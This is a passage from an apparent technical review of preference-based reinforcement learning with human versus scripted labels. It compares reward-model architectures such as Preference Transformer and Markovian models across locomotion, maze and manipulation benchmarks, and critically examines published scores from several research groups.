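*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is a platform for studying how good people's feedback is and what affects its quality, whereas Uni-RLHF is for collecting many labels. RLHF-Blender connects to an existing library of reward models. Both platforms have a sampler, a web interface and a translator that stores every answer in a standard format, and both work with either fixed recordings or a robot that is still training. Metz and colleagues prefer fixed recordings, because synchronizing an agent, a reward model and a person takes careful tuning.

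Both tools collect comparisons and ratings. In RLHF-Blender, annotators compare clips by dragging them into order, so one answer can rank more than two. They can also highlight the important parts of an image, correct a single action and demonstrate the task from scratch. Corrections and demonstrations suit the simple grid world that Metz and colleagues use as their example, where an action is a step or a turn. They are much harder to give for simulated robots. An action in Hopper is a set of joint forces, which nobody can enter by hand for every step, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to demonstrate continuous control tasks. This is one reason comparisons are so common on the robot benchmarks.

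One of RLHF-Blender's samplers shows progressively better behaviour during a session, which imitates labelling a robot's behaviour while it learns. It needs recordings already sorted by quality or age. Another sampler switches strategies during a session, for instance from random pairs to pairs on which the reward model does badly.

RLHF-Blender can store the annotator's identity and the time with each answer, which the three sets of human labels leave out. It can also store comments and how sure the annotator was. A researcher could use these records to check, for instance, whether the quality of answers fell towards the end of a long session.

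Metz and colleagues want to use such data to measure how reliably people choose. A common model multiplies the summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, people choose at random. If one clip's total reward is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Most researchers assume a value for $\beta$, especially when they simulate human answers. Metz and colleagues propose to estimate it from experiments and let it vary with the kind of feedback, the task and the stage of training. Knowledge, personality and fatigue probably matter too, but Metz and colleagues think that experiments can separate these only partly and that measuring every influence on its own is generally infeasible.

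Estimating $\beta$ requires a reward function known to be correct, so, like Yuan and colleagues' validation set, it measures only how well people reproduce a standard that someone has already chosen. Metz and colleagues suggest asking the same person the same question again later, which requires no such standard. An annotator who often changes their answer is unreliable whichever standard is used.

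Metz and colleagues had not yet run a large user study with the tool when they described it, and they expected that it might need substantial changes. Yuan and colleagues criticised it for this, and for being hard to extend to more environments. Their own platform has been used far more, but they report no repeated queries either, so we don't know how often a worker would give the same answer twice on Hopper or Walker2d.

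## Do methods keep their ranking when people replace the scripted teacher?

Methods do not reliably keep their ranking when human labels replace scripted ones. Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues each trained the same reward models on both kinds of label. Between them, they compared a Markovian reward model with a transformer in eight locomotion and AntMaze settings, and the better model changed with the label source in three. The two groups' results also conflict. On Hopper medium-replay with human labels, the transformer scored 73 points more than the Markovian model in Kim and colleagues' experiments but 64 points less in Yuan and colleagues'.

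### Preference Transformer's reward model

Kim and colleagues designed Preference Transformer for viewers whose judgement depends on the order of events and on striking moments. They cite Kahneman's psychological research as evidence that striking moments count for more, along with an eye-tracking study in which Atari players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more when a large reward or penalty was at stake.

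The model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but changes the sums inside it:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t \hat r^2_t}$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ now depends on every state and action from the start of the segment up to step $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including later steps. If the reward depended only on the current state and action and every weight were 1, the formula would reduce to the standard one.

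Suppose one robot moves fast for two steps and then falls, earning rewards of 3, 3 and −4, while another moves slowly and earns 0.5 at each step. If each step has a weight of one third, the totals are 0.67 and 0.5, and the formula gives a 54% chance that a viewer prefers the robot that fell. If the fall has a weight of 0.8 and the other two steps have 0.1 each, the first robot's total drops to −2.6 and the chance drops to 4%.

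The network computes these numbers in two stages. A transformer first turns the segment into one vector per step, and each vector depends only on the steps up to that point. A second layer then computes three things from each vector: the reward $\hat r_t$, a "query" vector $q_t$ and a "key" vector $k_t$. The queries and keys determine the weights. For a segment of $H$ steps,

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

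This is the attention to step $t$, averaged over all steps in the segment, and the weights in a segment add up to 1.

The weights are used only while the reward model learns from the preference labels. To assign rewards to the recordings, Kim and colleagues feed the network the last $H$ steps and keep only the final reward $\hat r_t$. IQL therefore gets no signal that a fall mattered more than the steps around it, unless the reward itself reflects this. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in policy training as future work.

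Predicting people's judgements of these tasks may not require such a model. When Hopper falls, the state includes the body's low height and tilt, so a Markovian model can learn a large penalty for that state. History clearly matters when a task involves counting. In Kim and colleagues' double-backflip experiment, the reward had to depend on how many rotations the robot had already made, and an agent with a Markovian reward model failed to learn the trick. But none of the standard locomotion or AntMaze tasks requires anything similar.

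They also looked at the reward and weight the model had learned for two segments from a large maze. In the successful segment, the reward rose as the ant approached the goal, and the weight spiked when it turned towards the goal. In the failed one, the reward stayed low and the weight spiked when the ant flipped over. This is what the design predicts, but these are two chosen examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often the spikes coincide with events people consider important.

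### The first paired test

Kim and colleagues compared three reward models: the Markovian model, Preference Transformer and an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. The LSTM's reward depends on history but gives every step equal weight, so comparing it with the Markovian model shows the effect of history alone.

They trained each reward model once on scripted labels and once on their own expert labels, then trained a policy with IQL. They repeated everything eight times with new random seeds for both the reward model and the policy. All scores in the table are normalised and measured under the task reward.

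| Dataset | IQL with task reward | Markovian, scripted | Markovian, human | LSTM, scripted | LSTM, human | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 83.1 | 62.8 | 11.6 | 72.3 | 57.9 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 73.6 | 80.0 | 57.8 | 86.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 69.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 73.1 | 65.7 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 71.3 |
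| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.8 | 110.0 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.4 | 110.0 | 110.1 |
| **Locomotion average** | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| **AntMaze average** | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 50.0 | 49.4 |

With scripted labels, the LSTM had the best locomotion average, and Preference Transformer was half a point ahead of the Markovian model. With human labels, Preference Transformer came first and nearly matched the task reward, while the Markovian model lost 17 points and the LSTM lost 15. A researcher choosing a method from the scripted results would have picked the LSTM, which scored 71 with human labels, compared with 84 for Preference Transformer.

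The change in ranking comes entirely from Hopper. On the two Walker2d datasets, the three models' average scores are within six points of each other with either kind of label, and the LSTM is slightly ahead with human labels. Hopper medium-replay alone accounts for three quarters of the Markovian model's fall.

Hopper medium-expert is the other source of the change, and its scores are very noisy. The standard deviation across the eight runs is between 24 and 38 for every combination of model and labels, and 41 with the task reward. With scripted labels, Preference Transformer scored 39.1 there. Any score above 61 would have put it ahead of the LSTM and won it the scripted comparison.

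On AntMaze, the order was the same with both kinds of label: Preference Transformer, then the LSTM, then the Markovian model. Preference Transformer's average barely moved, but this hides two large changes that cancel out. With human labels it gained 19 points on the large maze with hand-picked destinations and lost 25 on the large maze with random ones. (One scripted entry looks like a slip. Preference Transformer's score on the medium "play" maze repeats the LSTM's to the second decimal, and the published average implies about 64.2 instead of 66.1. This makes no difference to the order.)

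The AntMaze result counts against the idea that the transformer wins because it models human judgement. Preference Transformer beat the Markovian model by 24 points with scripted labels, which come from adding up the task reward with equal weights, as the standard formula assumes. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gives a better-shaped reward, which is plausible in a maze where the task reward is zero except at the goal. If so, much of the transformer's advantage doesn't come from modelling how people judge clips.

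They also checked the AntMaze ranking without the task reward. Evaluators compared pairs of anonymised runs from policies trained with different reward models, skipping pairs in which both ants had failed equally. They preferred Preference Transformer's policies to those of both other models. The evaluators were again the authors, and it is easy to see whether an ant reaches the goal, so one would expect their preferences to agree with the scores.

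Finally, they tried giving IQL's policy and value networks a little history by adding the previous step's predicted reward as an input. IQL assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is false for the transformer and the LSTM. Preference Transformer's score fell from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion and from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze, while the LSTM's fell from 71.0 to 51.9 on locomotion and from 24.3 to 20.0 on AntMaze. They attribute the drops to IQL's settings, which its designers tuned for the Markovian case. Preference Transformer still scored higher than the LSTM on both groups of tasks.

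### Crowdsourced labels and three learning algorithms

Yuan and colleagues used their crowdsourced labels to repeat the comparison between the Markovian model and the transformer on nine locomotion and six AntMaze datasets, leaving out the LSTM. Besides IQL, they used two other offline algorithms. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain. TD3BC takes an algorithm designed for online learning and adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. Each result is an average of three runs.

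| Study and algorithm | Tasks | Task reward | Markovian, scripted | Markovian, human | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, IQL | locomotion | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, IQL | locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL | locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC | locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
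| Kim and colleagues, IQL | AntMaze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues, IQL | AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL | AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC | AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |

With IQL, Yuan and colleagues' locomotion averages were almost the same with human labels as with scripted ones. The Markovian reward model beat the transformer by about four points with either kind of label, and both scored 8 to 13 points below the task reward. This is the setting closest to Kim and colleagues' test, in which switching to human labels lowered the Markovian model's score by 17 points and raised the transformer's by almost four.

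With TD3BC, the Markovian model went from 11 points ahead with scripted labels to 20 points behind with human ones. Several of these results depend on a few runs that went badly. For example, the Markovian model scored 74.5 on Walker2d medium-expert with a standard deviation of 59, which probably means that one of the three runs failed. On Hopper medium, the transformer with human labels reached 99.4, far above the 60.4 that TD3BC got from the task reward. The published TD3BC scores for the task reward are also doubtful, because all three Walker2d entries are identical to IQL's, including the standard deviations.

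CQL did poorly with any labels. On Hopper medium-replay, three of the four combinations of reward model and labels scored about 2, meaning the robot barely hopped. Yuan and colleagues call this policy collapse, and they recommend IQL as the most consistent algorithm. That recommendation holds up well on AntMaze, where IQL beat CQL and TD3BC with both reward models and both kinds of label. On locomotion, the best algorithm depends on the reward model. With human labels, IQL led by 21 points with the Markovian model, but TD3BC was almost three points ahead of IQL with the transformer.

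The two groups' AntMaze results are the most informative to compare, because both groups used the same algorithm on the same four medium and large mazes. Yuan and colleagues' transformer averaged 51.1 with human labels, close to the 49.4 in the Preference Transformer paper. Their Markovian model averaged 51.7, compared with 20.2 in that paper.

The gap is just as large with scripted labels (57.5 compared with 26.3), so the annotators can't be the cause. The likelier reasons are that Yuan and colleagues had more queries and longer segments, and that they built the Markovian model differently. They averaged three networks and limited their outputs to between −1 and 1, while Kim and colleagues used a single network with no limit. That would mean the transformer's 29-point lead on AntMaze in the first study came at least as much from a weak baseline as from the transformer itself.

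### Opposite results on Hopper medium-replay

Both groups used IQL on this dataset, and each found that only one of the two reward models trained on human labels produced a policy that could hop, but they disagree about which one.

| Reward model and labels | Kim and colleagues: 500 queries, 100 steps, 8 runs | Yuan and colleagues: 2,000 queries, 200 steps, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian, human | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 87.1 ± 6.1 |
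| Transformer, human | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| Markovian, scripted | 62.8 ± 9.4 | 70.1 ± 14.3 |
| Transformer, scripted | 94.2 ± 6.1 | 64.4 ± 21.5 |

The headline comparison in both papers depends heavily on this one dataset. Without it, the transformer's lead over the Markovian model with human labels shrinks from 21 points to 4 in Kim and colleagues' locomotion average. In Yuan and colleagues' average, the transformer goes from 4 points behind to 3 points ahead. With the dataset removed, the transformer therefore has a small advantage in both studies. I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size, because I dropped the dataset after seeing the results and the remaining gap is smaller than the spread between runs on several datasets.

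The scores don't show that experts and paid workers gave labels of different quality. Each set of labels produced a policy that scored above 84 with one of the two reward models, so both sets contain enough information to teach Hopper to hop. The two groups also received nearly the same instructions.

The labels do matter within each study. Only the labels changed between the scripted and human rows, and the model that failed on human labels did much better on scripted ones. The failing model was different in each study, but both times a test with scripted labels alone would have missed the weakness. The evidence from the second study is less reliable, because the transformer's scripted score of 64.4 ± 21.5 is identical to TD3BC's score with the task reward on the same dataset, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

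The crowdsourced set has four times as many queries, which may have helped Yuan and colleagues' Markovian model, since it scored about half as high with only 100 random queries. But a shortage of labels can't explain the first study's 11.6, because Gao and colleagues' rerun on the same expert labels reached 64.3. It also can't explain why the transformer did much worse with 2,000 labels than with 500.

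With 200-step segments, each preference label covers twice as many steps as with 100-step segments, so it gives less information about each step. The longer segments may also leave out useful examples. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so if a segment has to come from a single episode, the annotators never saw any attempt that lasted fewer than 200 steps. Medium-replay datasets contain many early, clumsy attempts, and leaving out the short ones might make it hard to learn what a fall looks like. This should affect both reward models, though, and neither group reports comparing segment lengths.

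The Markovian model's result in the first study depended heavily on the random seed. Its eight scores averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. Because a Hopper policy can't score much below zero, one run must have scored about 80 or more, and the other seven must have averaged less than 2. All eight runs used the same code and the same 500 labels, but only one produced a policy that hopped well.

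This also shows how little we can learn from three runs. If a method succeeds in one run out of eight on average, all three runs will fail about two-thirds of the time, and the table will show a low score with a tiny standard deviation. The transformer's 22.7 ± 0.8 could equally be an unlucky draw of this kind or a consistent failure.

I think differences in implementation, together with chance, are the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Gao and colleagues' rerun raised the Markovian score by more than 50 points without any new labels. The two groups also trained the transformer differently. Yuan and colleagues wrote their own version, with batches of 64 examples instead of 256 and a different training schedule. Even when both groups gave IQL the task reward, their scores differed by 14 points.

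The strongest evidence comes from within the crowdsourced study. With the same human labels for Hopper medium-replay, the better reward model depends on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Markovian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| CQL | 1.8 | 53.0 |
| TD3BC | 25.8 | 41.4 |

CQL and TD3BC probably could not have scored 53 and 41 if the transformer had learned a useless reward. More likely, both reward models learned something useful but imperfect, and each algorithm is robust to different flaws. Settling the question would require running both groups' code on both sets of labels, with at least eight runs each. Both sets are public and a single IQL run takes about an hour, so the experiment would take little compute.

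### Methods that change the recipe

Because learning rewards from human labels is difficult, other groups have changed the method more radically. Their locomotion results help show whether a history-dependent reward is necessary.

An and colleagues argued that a label is direct evidence of which clip a person prefers, but only indirect evidence of how good each step was. They also found that a reward model trained on Hopper preferences tracked the task reward badly. Their method, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), skips the reward model and has two stages.

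First, they train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. They add a smoothness penalty that pulls the prediction towards 50% when the two segments overlap almost completely, since no viewer could tell them apart. Without the penalty, the network sometimes gave very different answers for two such segments.

In the second stage, the network labels random pairs from the recordings, and the policy learns to act more like the preferred segment than the other one. The method measures the distance $d$ between a policy and a segment as the average gap between the action the policy would take and the action in the recording. If the first segment is the better one, the policy's score is

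$$s = \log \frac{\exp(-d_1)}{\exp(-d_1) + \exp(-\lambda d_2)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, only the difference between the distances would matter. A policy at distances of 1 and 2 would score −0.31, and so would one at distances of 2 and 3, although it has moved away from the good segment. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are −0.69 and −0.97, so the policy is penalised for drifting away from both.

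An and colleagues tested DPPO on human labels for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and two groups of manipulation tasks. They report that it matched or beat earlier methods, including Preference Transformer, on every task. This shows that a method can do well on human locomotion labels without any reward model, history-dependent or not.

Hindsight Preference Learning, by Gao and colleagues, scores each step using the steps that follow it, whereas Preference Transformer uses the steps that came before. The theory is that people judge an action by how it turned out. A viewer may not mind if Hopper leans too far forward and recovers, but the same lean looks like a mistake if Hopper falls a second later.

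Their reward for a step therefore depends on the current state and action and on a compressed summary of the steps that follow. A separate network learns from the unlabelled recordings which futures tend to follow each state and action, and the method averages the reward over many of these futures. The final reward no longer depends on what came next in one recording, so it is Markovian, and IQL can use it without the mismatch that Preference Transformer has.

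*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. Its method uses only ten labelled pairs to label 10,000 more automatically. A network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a vector, so that similar-looking clips have similar vectors. The method then measures how closely each unlabelled clip corresponds to each labelled one using optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible.

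Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the method has to label a new pair, C and D. The matching gives a strength of 0.4 to A–C and B–D, and 0.1 to A–D and B–C. The evidence that C is better is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the evidence that D is better is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The difference, rescaled so that the maximum is 1, is 0.6 in favour of C. With ten labelled pairs, the method adds up the evidence from all of them and discards new pairs with weak results. It then trains an ordinary Markovian reward model on the rest and runs IQL.

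On Hopper medium-replay, this Markovian model scored 91.1 over five runs with ten of the human labels from the Preference Transformer project. Without the extra automatic labels, it scored 36.5. So a reward based only on the current state and action can train Hopper to hop from human labels, even on the dataset where the first study's Markovian model failed.

Luu and colleagues compared their method with eight others. Their main comparison used human labels for Hopper medium-replay and scripted labels for the other three locomotion datasets. They say scripted labels didn't work for any baseline on Hopper medium-replay, even in large numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the scripted scores of 63 to 94 in the two earlier studies, or with their own reference run, which scored 91.3 on that dataset with scripted labels for the additional pairs.

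On the three datasets with scripted labels, LiRE, which ranks many clips in one list, averaged 95.8 and the new method averaged 93.4. On the only dataset with human labels, LiRE scored 52.1 and the new method scored 91.1, so the new method's overall lead over LiRE depends on that dataset. The teacher and the dataset changed together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. DPPO averaged 58.7 across the four datasets, below the plain Markovian model's 65.3, but this test used ten labels per dataset and DPPO's designers had used 100 to 500.

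Luu and colleagues also ran their own method with human labels on the other three datasets:

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |

The 17-point drop on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset is large, although they describe the drop on Walker2d as slight. The resulting score of 90.8 is below the 100.7 that IQL reached there in their tests with a reward of zero everywhere. All three of Kim and colleagues' reward models scored at least 108 on this dataset with 100 human labels, so the labels as a whole are informative. The new method probably does worse because it has only ten labels. If one of them is wrong or unusual, the matching step spreads it to thousands of automatic labels. They didn't run the competing methods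 with human labels on these three datasets, so the results don't show whether the ranking changes.

### Which claims about architecture hold up?

Markovian reward models can learn from real human preferences. Kim and colleagues wrote that earlier approaches "fail to work" on their human labels, and in their experiments the Markovian model did fail on AntMaze and Hopper medium-replay. But other groups have since obtained good results from Markovian models on the same tasks, in one case with the same labels and the same method.

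The results give some support to the weaker claim that the transformer has an advantage with human labels in particular. In the eight comparisons between the two models, the transformer led four times with scripted labels and seven times with human ones, and every change of leader was in its favour. With human labels it trailed only for IQL on Yuan and colleagues' locomotion datasets, and it no longer trails there if Hopper medium-replay is excluded. However, the comparisons aren't independent, since six of them use the same crowdsourced labels, and one of the seven wins is by only 0.2 points.

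Yuan and colleagues describe the transformer as more stable and better on average than the Markovian model, especially on tasks with sparse rewards such as AntMaze. Their results support this for CQL and TD3BC. With IQL, the algorithm they recommend, the two models perform about equally on AntMaze, and the transformer does worse on locomotion.

It is less clear why the transformer would help. Unlike the Markovian model, Preference Transformer uses history, weights the steps unequally and has a different kind of network. Only the LSTM comparison helps separate these differences, and it suggests that history alone doesn't explain the gain. With human labels, the LSTM beat the Markovian model by 9 points on locomotion and 4 on AntMaze, but trailed Preference Transformer by 13 and 25. No experiment in these papers keeps the transformer and removes only the weights, so the benefit of the weighting,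 the most distinctive part of the theory about how people judge clips, remains untested.

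## What happens on manipulation tasks?

On simulated arms and hands, policies trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on scripted labels. The average loss from using human labels was under five points for every reward model on Robosuite, but reached 17 on locomotion. However, scores on several of the manipulation tasks are too noisy or too low to show an effect of the labels.

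### Robosuite: lifting a cube and moving a can

Kim and colleagues tested their three reward models on the manipulation tasks lift and can, as well as on locomotion and AntMaze. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs of 50 trials each.

| Dataset | IQL with task reward | Markovian, scripted | Markovian, human | LSTM, scripted | LSTM, human | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, human |
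|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, one skilled operator | 96.8 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Lift, six operators | 86.8 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 74.5 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Can, six operators | 56.3 | 59.0 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 30.5 | 55.3 | 50.5 |
| **Average** | 78.56 | 77.31 | 72.81 | 73.37 | 68.69 | 77.63 | 74.68 |

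The models scored lower with human labels than with scripted ones, by 4.5 points for the Markovian model, 4.7 for the LSTM and 3 for the transformer. Variation between runs gives each of these differences a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the drops are probably real but small. The three models ranked in the same order with both kinds of label. The transformer beat the Markovian model by only 0.3 points with scripted labels and 1.9 with human ones, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the transformer significantly outperforms other methods on manipulation.

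Nearly all of the loss from using human labels comes from the six-operator can dataset, where scores fell by an average of 13 points across the three models. On the six-operator lift dataset, they fell by an average of 3 points. On the two datasets from a single skilled operator, the models' gains and losses cancelled out.

This pattern fits how the recordings were made. A person steered every recorded movement, so a policy that copies a skilled operator already succeeds often, and mistakes in the reward do little harm. IQL's last step is a weighted form of copying, which makes this more likely. When the recordings come from six operators of varying skill, the reward has to distinguish good recordings from clumsy ones, and wrong labels can hurt. The extra labels for the six-operator datasets did not prevent the loss on the can task. The lift task is easy enough that every policy trained on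 the six operators' recordings succeeded at least 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues did not run plain imitation on these datasets, or IQL with a reward of zero everywhere. Either control would show how much any reward contributes, so without one the explanation is plausible but untested.

The difference from locomotion is also largely due to one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. Without it, the Markovian model's loss on the other three locomotion datasets is 5.8 points, close to its 4.5 on Robosuite. A Hopper episode ends when the robot loses its balance, so a reward that is slightly wrong about posture can ruin a whole trial, whereas an arm that fumbles a can may be able to try again.

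The human and scripted teachers also judged clips by different criteria. The scripted teacher compares summed task reward, which is sparse in Robosuite, so it can distinguish two clips only if at least one arm completes the task during the clip. If neither does, both sums are zero, and the teacher's formula in the paper has no option for a tie. A person can still see that one arm is holding the can and the other has missed it. Kim and colleagues told annotators to favour the arm that catches the object and, if that did not decide it, the arm that moves the object further.

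The human labels did no better on average and clearly worse on can with six operators, although one would expect them to be more informative. The wording of the instructions may be part of the reason. If a recording continues after the can has landed in the bin, the task reward is higher for a clip in which the can is already there, but an annotator who follows the written rule literally would prefer a clip in which the arm is still carrying it. Yuan and colleagues added rules for such cases on the pen and hammer tasks, but the Robosuite instructions have none.

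### Adroit: the only manipulation tasks with crowdsourced labels

The paid workers labelled no robot arm. All their manipulation labels are for the simulated hand, and only the pen task gives scores high enough to compare. These are Yuan and colleagues' normalised scores for IQL, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Reward | Pen, human demonstrations | Pen, cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 78.5 ± 8.2 | 83.4 ± 8.2 |
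| Markovian, scripted | 50.2 ± 15.8 | 59.9 ± 1.1 |
| Markovian, human | 57.3 ± 28.9 | 62.9 ± 23.4 |
| Transformer, scripted | 63.7 ± 21.0 | 64.7 ± 25.4 |
| Transformer, human | 66.1 ± 10.5 | 62.3 ± 20.9 |

Human labels gave higher scores in three of the four comparisons, but by at most 7 points, far less than the spread between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, a researcher needs about 100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. In the table, learned rewards of either kind do seem to fall short of the task reward, by 12 to 28 points.

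The door and hammer tasks are even less useful. With IQL, policies trained on the task reward score 3.1 on door-cloned, 1.8 on hammer-human and 1.5 on hammer-cloned, and those trained on learned rewards all score below 2. Door-human is barely better, with scores between 3 and 7. If a policy cannot open the door even when trained on the benchmark's own reward, scores on that task cannot show whether the labels were good. An and colleagues left out the other Adroit tasks for this reason.

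In Yuan and colleagues' Adroit results, the Markovian model averages 53.5 with scripted labels and 49.3 with human ones, but 97% of that drop comes from hammer-expert. The score there fell from 127.4 to 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62. Those numbers fit two runs near 127 and one near 20, so a single failed run probably accounts for almost the whole difference. Workers may never have labelled hammer-expert, which is one of the three datasets for which Yuan and colleagues list no human labels.

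The learning algorithm mattered much more than whether the labels came from humans or scripts. On pen-expert, CQL scored between 120 and 138 with the learned rewards but −1.4 with the task reward, while TD3BC scored at most 35 with the learned rewards and 122.5 with the task reward. Replacing scripted labels with human labels changed the score by at most 17 points for any combination of algorithm and reward model. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the reversal between CQL and TD3BC. The scale of the rewards is one possible cause, since the Markovian model's outputs are limited to between −1 and 1.

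Adroit makes up 12,000 of the 62,000 crowdsourced queries, or 19%. Two thirds of the Adroit queries are for the door and hammer recordings, on which all methods score near the bottom of the scale. The other 4,000, about 6% of all queries, are for manipulation tasks on which better labels could visibly improve the policy.

### Expert labels for the pen

An and colleagues used the pen labels from the Preference Transformer project. A high share of these labels contradict the task reward. DPPO, their method, which doesn't use a reward model, scored 76.3 on the human demonstrations and 75.1 on the cloned data. Preference Transformer with IQL scored 53.0 and 42.9 with the same labels.

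They also report that DPPO beat algorithms trained on the task reward itself. They suggest that those algorithms may struggle because they estimate the value of actions, which DPPO doesn't do, and an action in the pen task consists of 24 numbers, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks they tested.

However, the result depends on a weak reference score. In their runs, IQL with the task reward scored 53.8 and 51.3, with standard deviations of about 37 over five runs. In Yuan and colleagues' runs it scored 78.5 and 83.4, slightly higher than DPPO. Since IQL also estimates values, the number of dimensions cannot be a general obstacle for methods that do so. The evidence that DPPO outperforms Preference Transformer is stronger, because An and colleagues ran both on the same labels. The size of the gap is still uncertain because Preference Transformer's scores varied widely between runs.

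### Franka Kitchen

An and colleagues built each query for their Kitchen labels by picking two recordings at random and then a random segment from each. They chose this procedure themselves because Kim and colleagues had not described theirs in detail.

The simulated kitchen offers six sub-tasks, and the robot has to complete four of them in order: open the microwave, move the kettle to the top left burner, switch on the light and slide open a cabinet. The other two, turning on a burner and opening a hinged cabinet, earn no reward. An and colleagues applied three rules:

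1. The better robot is the one that completes more of the four goal tasks, in order.
2. If they are level, the better robot completes fewer of the two useless tasks.
3. If they are still level, the better robot is already working on another goal task.

Suppose both robots open the microwave at the same time, then one turns on a burner while the other reaches for the kettle. The task reward is the same for both clips, because it gives no credit for a burner or for a kettle that has not reached its target position. The second rule favours the robot that reaches for the kettle. The labels therefore reflect wasted effort and unfinished work, which the task reward does not. They are still close to a count of completed steps, so a program with access to the simulator could apply most of the same criteria.

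The table shows the normalised scores over five runs. A score of 50 means completing about two of the four goal tasks. All rows except the first use the human labels.

| Method | Kitchen mixed | Kitchen partial |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with task reward | 50.6 ± 6.2 | 58.8 ± 6.5 |
| DPPO | 52.5 ± 3.1 | 49.4 ± 5.7 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 48.0 ± 11.9 | 40.2 ± 12.3 |
| Preference Transformer with CQL | 12.3 ± 7.7 | 14.1 ± 13.0 |
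| Preference Transformer, imitating the best 10% of recordings | 40.9 ± 9.0 | 53.4 ± 9.0 |

With 100 labels per dataset, DPPO averaged 51.0, less than four points below IQL with the task reward. CQL scored only 10.7 and 12.9 even with the task reward, so the labels do not explain its poor results.

The last row shows that the labels need only a simple method here. The reward model ranks the recordings and the policy copies the top tenth, with no estimate of any action's value. An and colleagues write that DPPO outperforms such imitation baselines on all tasks, but in their own results imitation scores four points higher on the partial dataset.

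Their smoothness penalty also closed most of the gap between DPPO and the older method, Preference Transformer with IQL. It raised the older method's average from 44.1 to 49.4, 1.6 points below DPPO. The published score with the penalty is 49.4 ± 5.2 on both datasets, which may be a copying error.

On Kitchen, the IQL settings also limit how much any reward can matter. An and colleagues set $\beta$, which controls how strongly the policy favours better actions, to 0.5 for Kitchen and the pen and to 3 for locomotion. In the imitation step, an action worth 1 more than the average for its state therefore gets a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ on Kitchen and the pen and $e^{3} \approx 20$ on locomotion. Value scales differ between tasks, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the manipulation policies stay closer to plain imitation.

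The Kitchen results do not show whether human labels work better or worse than scripted ones. An and colleagues report average performance for scripted labels. They say that DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL did about as well with these as with human labels. Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse with scripted labels.

### Meta-World

The Meta-World tasks allow a more direct comparison, because the same method was trained on both kinds of label. Luu and colleagues start from ten labelled pairs per task and extend them to 50,000 automatically labelled pairs by comparing videos. They report these success rates:

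| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| **Average** | 67.6 | 67.2 |

No task differs by more than two points. On Walker2d medium-expert, the same method lost 17 points when human labels replaced scripted ones.

One reason may be that it is easier to see whether a door or drawer is open than to judge a gait. The pretrained video network may also help, because videos of everyday activities probably include people opening doors and drawers. Luu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

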